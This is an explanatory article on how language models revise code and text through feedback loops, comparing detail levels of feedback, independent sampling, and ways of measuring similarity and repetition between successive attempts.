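# Exploration and repetition when language models revise their work from feedback

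## What is a refinement loop, and when does it explore?

In a refinement loop, a language model attempts a task, receives feedback, and tries again until an attempt passes some check or the model reaches its limit on attempts. An attempt can be a program, a mathematical answer, a written draft, or a call to an external tool. The feedback can come from a set of tests, a person, a second model, or the same model. Most research on these loops concerns code, because a computer can easily run each program and report the result.

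Later attempts vary a lot in how much they differ from earlier ones. A model may drop its approach and try something else, or it may return almost the same text several times in a row with a few characters changed. The difference matters because a loop that stays with one wrong idea uses its whole budget on it.

### One task, three attempts

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a set of coin values and an amount, and returns the smallest number of coins that add up to the amount. The task comes with three tests, all using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. The amount 6 needs two coins (3 + 3), the amount 8 needs two (4 + 4), and the amount 10 needs three (4 + 3 + 3).

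The model begins with a largest-first program, which repeatedly takes the largest coin that fits and subtracts it from the amount. This gives the right answer for 8, but for 6 it picks 4, 1 and 1 (three coins), and for 10 it picks 4, 4, 1 and 1 (four coins). The loop sends the program back to the model with a note of the two failures.

The next version is patched to run the same largest-first routine three times (with all the coins, without the 4, and with only the 1) and return the best result. It now gets 6 right, because the run without the 4 finds 3 + 3. For 10, the runs give four, four and ten coins, so the program still fails.

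The last program no longer uses the largest-first rule. It works out the fewest coins for 1, then for 2, then 3, and so on up to the target, each time adding one coin to the best answer it has stored for a smaller amount. The stored answer for 6 is two coins, so adding a 4 gives three coins for 10. This method works for any set of coins.

Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, studied such loops on competitive programming problems and wrote attempt number i as

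cᵢ ~ π( · | p₁, c₁, p₂, c₂, …, cᵢ₋₁, pᵢ)

Here π is the model, p₁ is the prompt that contains the task, and each later p is the feedback on the attempt before it. The sign ~ means "drawn from", since a model assigns probabilities to possible texts and the loop draws one of them. The bar means "given", so the prompt for the last coin program contains both earlier programs and both failure reports. The sequence of prompts and attempts is a trajectory, and its final program is the submission.

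Real trajectories are less tidy. In one from Zheng and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had to write a program that sorts a list by rotating segments of it. Its first program sorted the list directly and then printed meaningless rotations, some by a negative number of places. Its second crashed. Its third had a sound idea, which was to move the smallest remaining number to the front at each step. But by then the prompt had also told the model to start from a naive solution, so we can't attribute the change of method to the test results alone.

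### Self-Refine

*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), an influential early version of the loop, used no tests. A single model generated an output, wrote feedback on it and then revised it, for at most four rounds. The method needs no training, only a few worked examples in the prompt. The prompt also includes all earlier outputs and feedback, which is intended to let the model learn from its mistakes and avoid repeating them.

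Across seven tasks, the gains were large where quality is a matter of degree. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The weak point in mathematics was the feedback. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the gain exceeded five points when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong. The main comparison was with a single attempt by the same model, so the gains combine the effects of feedback and extra attempts.

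Loops were common in programming by 2026. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of the professional developers surveyed used coding agents at work at least weekly. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command that sends an agent back to work until it meets a stated goal or reaches a turn limit. However, 63% of respondents to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

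### How much the feedback contains

Feedback granularity is the amount of detail in the feedback. The table shows what a loop could return for the same largest-first coin program.

| Kind of feedback | Content |
|---|---|
| Try again | "Give it another try." |
| Pass or fail | The program failed. |
| Failed tests | For 6: expected 2, got 3. For 10: expected 3, got 4. |
| All tests | The same, and for 8: expected 2, got 2. |
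| Debugger trace | For 6: after the 4-coins, 2 left to pay, 1 coin used; after the 3-coins, 2 left, 1 used; after the 1-coins, 0 left, 3 used. |

"Try again" and a bare "failed" carry nearly the same information, because a loop only continues after a failure. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) therefore used a bare failure notice as a placebo to compare with real test output. Everything below "try again" in the table is execution feedback, which comes from running the program. Zheng and colleagues compared these four kinds and ended every message with the same request to try again. Their trace came from LDB, a debugging method that splits a program into blocks, prints the intermediate values, and then has the model name the block that went wrong.

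Language models are unreliable at predicting what a program will do when it runs, and *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) describes traces as meant to fill that gap. Other designs provide feedback that is more detailed than test results but less detailed than a full trace. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes one, FLARE, in which a small diagnostic model marks the lines most likely to contain the fault. Detail can also matter when the feedback is plain prose. When Madaan and colleagues replaced specific criticism with generic remarks, ChatGPT's score for rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2, though its score for speeding up code fell only from 27.5 to 26.0.

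However, every step in the coin trace correctly applies the largest-first rule. The fault is in the rule itself, and no line of the trace identifies it.

### Exploration and exploitation

Exploitation means making a small change to the current solution, as in the patched coin program, while exploration means trying a substantially different one, as in the last program. Many pairs of attempts fall between the two, and researchers place them using a similarity score from 0 to 1.

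Exploitation is the better choice when the method is sound but the program contains a small mistake. For example, if the model had begun with the table of stored answers but made it one entry too short, it should have added the missing entry. Starting over would have discarded a nearly finished program and risked new errors. When the method itself is wrong, exploration is the better choice, because small changes can at best move the failure from one test to another. Zheng and colleagues argue that models usually fail on hard competition problems because they lack a working algorithm, and only occasionally because they make a mistake in writing one.

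A failed test, such as "Expected 3, got 4", does not show whether the draft contains a slip or uses a method that cannot work. *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025) had models criticise a draft without running it and recommend either refining it or writing a new one. Most of the models failed to give usable advice on correcting a wrong method.

The wording of the request may affect how closely a model sticks to its last attempt. Zheng and colleagues replaced "Give it another try" with an instruction to fix the failing test. With Llama 3.1 70B, success with one submission from three programs rose from 24.1% to 25.2%, while success with 100 submissions from 300 programs fell from 56.2% to 55.7%. They interpret this as a trade-off: closer repair helps a single try but reduces variety over many. But on a benchmark of 165 problems, half a point is less than one problem, so the fall is weak evidence. More detailed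 feedback also tends to keep the next attempt closer to the last. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) offers working developers a cruder rule: if a third run of the same command changes nothing, it is probably time to stop.

### Independent sampling and temperature

Independent sampling is a simple alternative to a refinement loop for the same budget. It discards the failed program and draws another from the original prompt, so every attempt is c ~ π( · | p₁). Because that prompt contains no earlier attempts or feedback on them, the model can't copy an earlier program or use what the tests revealed.

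Independent sampling depends on randomness in the model's output, and a setting called temperature controls how much there is. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every candidate. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. At T = 0 the model always writes the most likely token, and Verma found that repeated draws then returned the same program byte for byte. Verma therefore ran retries at 0.8. Zheng and colleagues used 1.0 when they wanted variety over hundreds of programs.

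A refinement loop can switch to a different approach even at temperature zero, because each round of feedback changes the prompt. A high temperature does not guarantee exploration, because ten samples of the coin program could differ in every variable name and still all take the largest coin first.

### Counting attempts fairly

To compare a loop with independent sampling, researchers split the tests into two sets. The loop may use the results of the public tests. The private tests stay hidden until the end and decide whether the submission is correct. If the public coin tests had covered only 6 and 8, the loop would have submitted the patched program, which would have failed a private test on 10.

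The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. It favors loops when each trajectory counts as one sample, because a trajectory of three attempts generates three programs. Zheng and colleagues therefore used pass n@k, the chance that at least one submission is correct when n are chosen from k generated programs using the public tests. Every program in a trajectory counts towards k.

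The ranking can flip when independent sampling gets as many attempts as the loop, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an independently drawn program has a 20% chance of being correct, a 10% chance of being wrong but passing the public tests, and a 70% chance of failing them. Suppose also that a loop of three attempts ends in a correct submission 40% of the time. Under pass@1, the loop scores 40% and independent sampling scores 20%. If independent sampling instead draws three programs and submits one that passes the public tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. Two thirds of passing programs are correct, so pass 1@3 is 43.8%, which is higher than the loop's 40%.

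The general formula follows the same steps:

pass n@k = 1 − Σ P(i) · M(i)

The sum runs over every i from 0 to k. P(i) is the chance that exactly i of the k programs pass the public tests, and M(i) is the chance that none of the submissions chosen from those i programs (at most n) is correct. In the example, P(0) is 0.343, M(0) is 1, and M(i) is one third for every larger i, so the result is 1 − 0.343 − 0.657/3 = 0.438. A benchmark score is the average over its problems.

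Zheng and colleagues found that the benefit of extra turns depended on the measure. Llama 3.1 70B's pass@10 kept rising as it took more turns, but with a limit of 100 programs and 10 submissions, trajectories longer than three attempts were wasteful. With one submission from three programs, a loop that returned the failed tests scored higher than independent sampling for Llama 3.1 405B (35.4% against 32.9%) and 70B (29.5% against 27.3%), but lower for the 8B model (10.9% against 11.9%) and GPT-4o (23.1% against 27.6%).

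Small models gain least from the loop. Verma gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters up to eight retries on short Python tasks. Feedback raised its success rate from 56.6% to 68.8%, but independent sampling reached 74.9%, even though the feedback quoted tests from the same suite used for scoring, which should have favoured the loop. At 7 billion parameters the two methods tied. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, looked only at 290 cases where eight earlier samples from a small model had all failed. A loop with the failed code and the test facts solved 26 of them, and independent sampling also solved 26.

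*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports a better result for loops. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, up to five successive repairs matched or beat five independent samples for three of the four models, all but the 8B one, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens across all four. The repairs ran at temperature zero and the samples at 0.8, so the comparison varied both the method and the temperature. Model strength cannot fully explain these differences, given GPT-4o's loss on the competition problems. The kind of task probably matters too, because a short function is more likely to fail from a small mistake that a repair can fix, while a solution to a competition problem is more likely to fail from using the wrong algorithm.

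## How is the similarity between successive attempts measured?

To tell whether a loop explored, researchers compare its attempts with one another. Success rates are not enough, because a loop that fails with five different algorithms and one that fails five times with the same algorithm both score zero. For code, Zheng and colleagues scored the textual similarity of each pair of consecutive programs in a trajectory.

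### From two programs to one score

Raw text exaggerates the difference between programs that differ only in names or spacing, so Zheng and colleagues normalise each program first. Python's parser turns the program into a syntax tree, which records what each part is (a loop, an addition, a function call) and what it contains. A script then renames the variables in order of appearance, and Python prints the tree back out as code in a standard format. Suppose one attempt contains

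```
total = 0
for coin in coins:  # add up the coins
    total += coin
```

and the next contains

```
s=0
for c in coins: s+=c
```

If the new names are v0, v1 and v2, both become

```
v0 = 0
for v1 in v2:
    v0 += v1
```

and their similarity is 1. The comment disappears because the parser discards comments.

Between 1% and 2% of the programs did not parse because of syntax errors, so Zheng and colleagues skipped the normalisation for them. Such a program keeps its original names and may therefore look less like its neighbour than it is. Numbering the variables can also magnify a small edit. If the next attempt introduces a new variable in its first line, the number of every later variable goes up by one, and many otherwise unchanged lines differ.

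The score itself comes from SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard difflib module. The Python documentation's *difflib* page explains how it works. It finds the longest unbroken run of items that the two sequences share, which for text means a run of characters. It then repeats the search in what remains to the left of that run and in what remains to the right, until it finds no more matches. The score is

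similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matched characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no character in common score 0.

The expression `sum(range(n))` adds the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, while `sum(range(n+1))` adds those from 0 to n, and `n*(n+1)//2` is the standard formula for that second sum. When n is 4, the three expressions give 6, 10 and 10.

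The longest run shared by `sum(range(n))` and `sum(range(n+1))` is `sum(range(n`, which has 11 characters. The two closing brackets also match, so the number of matching characters, M, is 13. The texts have 13 and 15 characters, so their total length, T, is 28 and the score, 2M/T, is 26/28, or about 0.93.

The longest run of characters shared by `sum(range(n+1))` and `n*(n+1)//2` is `(n+1)`, which has five. To its left, the "n" in "range" happens to match the "n" at the start of the second expression, which brings M, the number of matching characters, to 6. The texts have 15 and 10 characters, so the score is 2 × 6 / 25, or 0.48.

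Because the score measures text rather than behaviour, the two expressions that always agree score 0.48, while the two that give different answers score 0.93. The documentation's rule of thumb treats anything above 0.6 as a close match, so only the pair with different answers counts as close. Scores for such short texts are also sensitive to formatting. Just adding spaces around the plus sign, as Python's standard format does, would lower the 0.93 to 0.87.

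A low score between the sum and the formula is arguably right for studying exploration, since the method did change. But a model can also rewrite much of the text while keeping the same algorithm, for example by splitting a program into helper functions. The score also depends on order, because matching runs have to appear in the same sequence in both texts. If a program consists of two equally long functions with nothing in common and the next attempt swaps them, only one of them can match, so the score is 0.5 even though the program does exactly the same thing.

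When Zheng and colleagues repeated their analysis on the raw programs, the overall trend did not change. They infer that the models already kept naming and formatting consistent within a trajectory. The check rules out names and spacing as the source of their result, but both versions of the score compare text, so a score that compared the programs' methods might still give a different result.

### What happens to long programs

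SequenceMatcher's autojunk setting, which is on by default, applies to sequences of at least 200 items. If an item's occurrences after the first make up more than 1% of the sequence, the item is marked as "popular" and the search for matches ignores it. This makes sense for comparing files line by line, since blank lines recur everywhere and mean little, but it affects much of the text when the items are characters. In a program of 1,000 characters, every character that occurs 12 times or more is popular, which usually includes the space, the brackets and the common letters.

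A matching run can still contain popular characters, but the search generally has to find a rarer character first and extend the match outwards from it. Shared passages without a rare character can go uncounted, so the score of a long program tends to be too low. As an artificial example, compare a text of 200 b's with a text of one "a" followed by 200 b's. The score is 400/401 without the rule but 0 with it, because "b" counts as popular and the search has nothing to start from.

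A newer edition of the Python documentation's *difflib* page warns of "pathological cases" and advises users to consider turning the rule off. It also notes that the rule applies only to the second text, so the score for a 150-character program and a 250-character one can change when their order is reversed. Order can matter even without the rule, because when several runs tie for longest, SequenceMatcher takes the one that starts earliest in the first text. For example, "tide" against "diet" scores 0.25, while "diet" against "tide" scores 0.5.

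Zheng and colleagues do not report whether they turned autojunk off, and all three programs in their published sorting example are longer than 200 characters. If autojunk was on, their absolute scores are probably too low. A comparison between two kinds of feedback would be less affected, unless one kind led to longer programs, in which case part of the difference in scores could come from autojunk.

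Length affects the score even when autojunk is off. If an attempt keeps every character of the previous one and adds the same number of new characters, M is the old length and T is three times the old length, so the score is 0.67 although the model deleted nothing.

### Exact repeats

A stricter test is whether an attempt is identical to an earlier one. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, applied it to writing tasks in which a model had up to eight revisions to meet exact requirements, such as a word count. They computed a SHA-256 hash (a short fingerprint of a file's exact bytes) for every draft and counted a recurrence whenever an unsuccessful draft had the same hash as any earlier one, even if the two were not consecutive.

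Jiang and colleagues then sorted the failed trajectories by how they ended. A trajectory ends in a fixed point if its last three drafts are identical. It ends in a cycle if a block of two, three or four drafts, not all identical, appears twice in a row at the end. Trajectories have at most nine drafts, counting the initial one, so four is the longest block that fits twice. The remaining trajectories either contain a repeat without ending in one of these patterns or contain no repeat. These labels describe only the observed drafts, so a trajectory that ends in a fixed point might have escaped it on the next revision.

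Exact matching needs no threshold and produces almost no false alarms, but a single changed comma makes it miss a repeat. How much this matters depends on the temperature. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), in which GPT-5.5 repeatedly polished conference abstracts, reports that deterministic decoding reached exact fixed points sooner than the default temperature. Both settings led to what it calls a soft fixed-point region, where the text keeps changing slightly but never becomes substantially different. Exact matching would count every one of those drafts as new. Edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, shows that the changes have become small, but it needs a threshold for how small a change counts as a repeat.

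Recurrence rates also depend on which trajectories they cover. Jiang and colleagues report them as shares of failed trajectories, and they caution that a high share among a strong model's few failures does not mean the model repeats itself often. A model that fails 2 of 480 tasks and repeats itself on both has a recurrence rate of 100% among its failures but 0.4% across all tasks.

### New answers

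In mathematics, a model's full solution can change between attempts while its final answer stays the same. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts effective answers, those the model has not already given in the same trajectory. The measure of variety is E/T, where E is the number of effective answers and T is now the number of attempts. A model that answers 12, 15, 12, 18 and 15 has given three effective answers in five attempts, for a ratio of 0.6. A model that gives the same answer five times has a ratio of 0.2.

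The lowest possible ratio is 1/T, so it depends on the length of the trajectory. A model that succeeds on its first attempt has a ratio of 1 without exploring anything. Comparisons are most reliable among trajectories of equal length, and for one analysis Liu and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong five times in a row.

The ratio also doesn't measure how the model reached its answers. A model can reach the same wrong number by two unrelated methods, or reach five different numbers by repeating one wrong method with a different arithmetic slip each time. For programs, the ratio is of little use unless researchers first decide which programs count as the same, because otherwise almost any edit makes a program count as new.

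Some repetition would happen even without a loop. Liu and colleagues describe it with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer:

Coll = Σ q(y)²

The collision probability is the sum of q(y)² over all possible answers, where q(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and two others 10% each, the collision probability is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.66. It is provably never lower than exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, so a model that concentrates more on one answer has to repeat itself more often. In this example, exp(−H) is about 0.53.

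The repetition rate under independent sampling serves as a baseline, because a high rate in a feedback loop could come from the loop or from a model that strongly prefers one answer. Suppose that independent samples from a model repeat an answer 66% of the time. If the same model in a loop also repeats its first answer in 66% of second attempts, the feedback has had no visible effect on repetition. A rate of 90% would suggest that seeing the earlier attempt made repetition more likely.

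### Meaning, structure and method

Text embeddings are meant to compare what texts are about. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model, to follow ideas, code and mathematical solutions over 12 attempts. Their two measures are

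drift from origin = 1 − cos(V₁, Vₜ)

turn-to-turn volatility = 1 − cos(Vₜ₋₁, Vₜ)

where Vₜ is the vector of attempt t and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, so both measures are then 0. Drift compares each attempt with the first, and volatility compares it with the one before.

Embeddings suit ideas that can be worded in many ways, where a paraphrase should count as a small change. They can mislead for programs, because correcting `range(n)` to `range(n+1)` may make a program work but barely change its vector. Two programs for the coin problem may also have similar vectors because both deal with coins and amounts, even if one takes the largest coin first and the other builds a table. Distances also depend on the embedding model, and a distance of 0.3 can't be converted to a SequenceMatcher score.

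Javaji and colleagues added two simpler measures. Lexical novelty is the share of two-word and three-word phrases in an attempt that appear in no earlier attempt. The growth factor is the length of an attempt divided by the length of the first. Together they can show when a similarity score is misleading. In one condition of the ideas task, Llama 3.1 8B's last response was more than 16 times as long as its first. Even if the last response contained the whole first response, SequenceMatcher's score for the two could not exceed 2/17, or about 0.12. Such a low score suggests a completely new text, but fewer than one in ten of the last response's phrases were new.

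Another option is to compare the structure of programs. Hess (2025), in *Analyzing Iterative Code Refinement*, studied Java programs that a model had repeatedly rewritten for readability, and matched each removed line with the added line most likely to have replaced it. Hess found that comparing characters was too strict when terms in a line only changed places, and that comparing tokens (here names, numbers and symbols) was too lenient when the structure changed. The thesis therefore combines both with a syntax-tree score, which compares the types of the main nodes in each line's tree. When a line can be parsed, the tree score makes up 50% of the total, tokens 25%, characters 20% and comments 5%. Hess tuned these weights on programs for which the correct line pairs were known.

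The sum and the formula have clearly different syntax trees, since one is a function call containing another call and the other is a division containing a multiplication. But a list of node types may not reflect a changed constant, even when a wrong constant is the only bug. Single lines are also hard to parse, so Hess had to add missing brackets and wrap fragments in dummy code. When that failed, the score was based on the text alone.

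The averages can also mislead. Hess paired two lines only if they scored at least 0.6, and counted the rest as deletions and insertions. The average similarity covers only the paired lines, so it can't fall below 0.6 even if the model replaced most of the program. A version with one edited line can have the same average as a version with fifty, so the average is informative only alongside the share of lines that stayed the same.

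None of these measures directly shows whether the method changed. To check this, a researcher can show another language model two programs and ask whether they use the same algorithm. This judge should not be told what feedback the loop gave or which program came first. A judge told that one program followed a detailed debugger trace, for example, might be biased toward reporting a small repair.

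Javaji and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge qualities such as novelty and readability, and they cite earlier work in which model judges agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. A model that judges these qualities well may still misjudge whether two programs use the same method, so its judgments of method need a separate check against programs that people have labelled. The judge also needs a precise definition of "same method", because one judge could reasonably classify the patched coin program as keeping the first program's method, while another could classify it as a small search over several largest-first solutions.

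### Change, variety within a trajectory, and variety across trajectories

Any of these measures can compare neighbouring attempts, all the attempts in one trajectory, or attempts from different trajectories. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

If a loop alternates between `sum(range(n+1))` and `n*(n+1)//2` for six attempts, every pair of neighbours scores 0.48, so each step looks like a substantial change. But the loop produces only two programs, and the last four attempts just repeat them. Averaging over all 15 pairs of attempts raises the similarity to 0.69, because six of the pairs are identical. Comparing each attempt with the most similar earlier one gives a score of 1 from the third attempt onwards, so the repetition is visible as soon as it starts.

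Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, also warn about code that a model changes and then changes back, and they compare each version with all earlier ones. Comparing beyond neighbouring versions matters even in short loops. Zheng and colleagues allowed three attempts, which gives at most two neighbouring pairs, and only a comparison of the first and third attempts would show a return to the first program.

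Conversely, a model may make a small edit at every step and still end far from where it began. Its volatility would stay low while its drift from origin kept growing.

Variety across trajectories is separate from both. Each letter in the table stands for a program that shares little text with the others, and each loop runs twice from the same prompt.

| Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Similarity of neighbours | Different programs in each trajectory | Different programs overall |
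|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A | B B B B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A B A B | A B A B | Low | 2 | 2 |
| A B C D | A B C D | Low | 4 | 4 |
| A B C D | E F G H | Low | 4 | 8 |

Successive attempts have low similarity in three of the four cases, although the number of different programs ranges from two to eight. The loop that never changes its program produces two different programs overall, as many as the loop that alternates between A and B.

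The most useful comparison depends on the budget. For a user who runs one trajectory, the variety within it determines how many ideas are tried. With hundreds of trajectories and many submissions, as in pass 100@300, variety across trajectories matters more. Zheng and colleagues attribute weaker results at large budgets to reduced diversity under detailed feedback. The score they report is consistent with this explanation, but it compares successive attempts within a trajectory and does not measure diversity across trajectories. A direct test would compare the final programs of different trajectories on the same problem. Peitek and colleagues did something similar when they revised three versions of the same Java file (the original, one with meaningless names and one without comments) and compared the results after equal numbers of revisions.

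Averages can also hide how the scores vary. A mean similarity of 0.6 could come from moderate edits at every step or from a mixture of near copies and complete rewrites, so Zheng and colleagues plot the whole distribution. The distribution still depends on which programs failed, because a loop stops once a program passes the public tests, which leaves no later attempt to compare. If one kind of feedback helps the model solve more of the easy problems on the second attempt, the remaining third attempts come from harder problems, and their similarity scores may differ for that reason alone.

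## Does more detailed feedback keep a model closer to its last attempt?

Zheng and colleagues found that when two Llama models received more detailed feedback on competitive programming problems, each program they wrote was more similar to the previous one, but the number of problems solved hardly changed. In a later experiment with Qwen models, more detail made successive attempts less similar. More detailed feedback has also clearly raised success on some tasks outside competitive programming.

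### Four levels of feedback on competition problems

The experiment used the 165 test problems of CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems, and two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Each trajectory had at most three attempts. After a failure on the public tests, the model received a bare verdict, the failed tests, both the failed and passed tests, or LDB's debugger trace.

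Elsewhere in the study, extra prompts made the models plan before writing code. The feedback comparison omitted these prompts so that any difference would come from the feedback.

At temperature 1.0, more detailed feedback shifted the similarity scores between consecutive programs towards 1. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploration to exploitation. The table shows success rates in percent. "1 of 3" means one submission chosen from three programs, and "100 of 300" means 100 submissions chosen from 300.

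| Feedback | 70B, 1 of 3 | 70B, 100 of 300 | 8B, 1 of 3 | 8B, 100 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent sampling) | 27.3 | 53.5 | 11.9 | 28.0 |
| Pass or fail | 28.8 | 55.9 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| Failed tests | 29.5 | 56.2 | 10.9 | 29.5 |
| Failed and passed tests | 29.5 | 55.0 | 10.7 | 30.4 |
| Debugger trace | 26.5 | 54.8 | 9.9 | 29.1 |

With 100 submissions, the best and worst feedback differ by 1.4 points for the 70B model and 1.8 points for the 8B model, or two or three problems at 0.6 points each. Telling the model only that its attempt "failed" gives most of the loop's advantage over independent sampling. The 70B model gains 2.4 points with this feedback, compared with 2.7 with the best feedback, and for the 8B model no other feedback does better.

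The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the feedback. For the 8B model with 100 submissions, Zheng and colleagues report 29.5% for failed tests in this comparison but 30.4% in another that appears to use the same setup. If these come from separate runs, chance alone can move a score by almost a point, which is as large as many of the gaps in the table. The only clearly larger gap is with a single submission, where the 70B model scored 3.0 points lower with the debugger trace than with failed tests, and also lower than with independent sampling.

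### Does lost variety explain the results?

Zheng and colleagues think detailed feedback gives weak results because it makes the model's attempts less varied, and that this matters most when the model lacks a working method.

Something besides lost variety probably lowered the models' scores when they were given the debugger trace. If lost variety were the main reason more detailed feedback lowers scores, the drop should grow with the number of submissions, since a user with 100 submissions benefits most from having many different programs. With one submission, the 70B model scored 3.0 points lower when given the trace than when given failed tests, but with 100 submissions it scored only 1.4 points lower. For the 8B model, the drop shrank from 1.0 to 0.4 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the single-submission runs used a temperature of 0.2 and the 100-submission runs used 1.0.

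Adding the passed tests had mixed results. For the 70B model, it made no difference with one submission and lowered the score by 1.2 points with 100, as the variety explanation predicts. For the 8B model, it lowered the score by 0.2 points with one submission and raised it by 0.9 with 100.

With 100 submissions, independent samples scored below all four loops for both models, even though they cannot copy one another and so might be expected to vary the most. Either the failed program is useful enough to outweigh some loss of variety, or being told that an attempt failed steers the model away from an approach it would otherwise keep choosing. The similarity scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

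The evidence better supports the idea that models lack a method. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues added planning prompts after each failure. Before its second attempt, the model had to think of possible solutions, and before its third it had to start from a naive one. The prompts raised the 70B model's success rate with 100 submissions from 56.2% to 59.6%, a gain more than twice the gap between the best and worst feedback. On TACO, a benchmark that sorts problems by difficulty, the same model's success rate went from 60.2% to 59.8% on easy problems and from 9.0% to 11.8% on the hardest ones with planning prompts.

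We would expect this if hard problems mostly require a better idea. But planning prompts also make the model write more before it answers, which could help for other reasons. A more direct test would sort the failed programs by whether they used the wrong method or just contained a small mistake, then compare the four kinds of feedback within each group.

### The effect of the request

The four kinds of feedback differ in more than detail. A debugger trace is much longer than a failure notice, and LDB also instructs the model to identify the faulty block and fix it. That instruction may lead the model to leave the other blocks alone whatever values the trace contains, so it could account for some of the similarity between attempts under LDB.

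Zheng and colleagues tested the wording of the request separately, always using failed tests as the feedback. They used two requests, "Give it another try" and the instruction to fix the failing test, each with and without first asking the model to analyse the failure. Success rates are again in percent.

| Request | 70B, 1 of 3 | 70B, 100 of 300 | 8B, 1 of 3 | 8B, 100 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
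| Try again | 24.1 | 56.2 | 7.0 | 30.4 |
| Fix the failing test | 25.2 | 55.7 | 6.7 | 29.3 |
| Analyse, then try again | 25.2 | 54.6 | 6.6 | 30.0 |
| Analyse, then fix | 24.9 | 55.9 | 6.3 | 27.5 |

All three alternatives slightly improved the 70B model's single-submission score and slightly lowered its score with 100 submissions. They lowered both scores for the 8B model. Asking the 8B model to analyse and then fix the program lowered its score with 100 submissions by 2.9 points, more than the 1.8-point gap between the best and worst feedback for that model. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the small model's weakness in multi-turn work.

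The wording can therefore matter as much as the amount of detail, so an experiment on detail should keep the request fixed. One useful condition would be to ask for the faulty block without printing any values, and another to print the values without asking for the block.

### When a trace made attempts less alike

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* comes close to the second of these conditions. It tested four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first went through an ordinary loop of up to five repairs, in which it saw the input, expected output and actual output of a visible test that failed. The study then reran the loop on tasks that still ended in an assertion failure, meaning that the program ran but gave a wrong answer. This time it added the values from the failing run as comments next to the lines that produced them, but it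 did not ask the model to judge each block.

The traces made attempts less similar to the previous ones. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks that call many libraries, the share of attempts that were identical resubmissions fell from 28% to 8%, and average similarity to the previous program fell from 0.96 to 0.91. On HumanEval, identical resubmissions fell from 23% to 6% and similarity from 0.90 to 0.79.

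The study's task selection may exaggerate this effect. It kept only tasks on which the ordinary loop had failed six times, and those trajectories are probably unusually repetitive. A second run with the ordinary feedback might also have repeated itself less, simply because the selection favoured unlucky first runs. The study did compare traces with fresh samples, but only on success, not on similarity.

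Even so, a fall from 28% to 8% is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more detail keeps a model closer to its last attempt. The models in the two studies may have behaved differently without a trace. A trace could encourage a moderate edit in either case, raising similarity if the model would otherwise rewrite its program and lowering it if the model would otherwise return the same program. Neither study tested this explanation, and the studies also differed in models, tasks and requests.

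In small models the effect is weak. Verma found that real test output raised similarity by at most 0.04 over a bare failure notice.

### How much feedback can reveal about a fault

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* also explains, using information theory, why detail ought to help. It assumes that the program has one faulty line, L, and measures how many bits of information the feedback provides about which line that is. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities, so finding one faulty line among 32 takes five bits. The study compares a pass-or-fail verdict, the program's output, and a full trace:

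I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

I stands for mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about L. The order holds because the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict, so each step can lose information about the fault but not add any.

A verdict provides at most one bit of information, and usually much less. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely edits and only one is right. Finding it takes about 10 bits. If the model tries one edit and fails, 999 remain, and the uncertainty has fallen by only log₂(1000/999), or 0.0014 bits. A model that relied on verdicts alone would need hundreds of attempts, so it has to use what it already knows about likely mistakes.

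A model without a trace of the run has to predict each step itself, and small errors add up. If it predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, its chance of getting 50 steps in a row right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

But the inequality only limits what a trace could reveal, and a model may fail to use that information. A long trace can even distract the model from the relevant part. The assumption that only one line is faulty is also false when the method itself is wrong, as in the largest-first coin program.

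The success rates in the study fit this account fairly well. On BigCodeBench, the loop with a trace of one failed test repaired 299 of the 1,014 remaining failures across the four models, while the same budget of fresh samples repaired 227. The loop's repair rate is therefore 29.5%, although the study's abstract states 26.7%. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of contest-style problems, the same loop repaired 22 of 449 failures and fresh samples repaired 29, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

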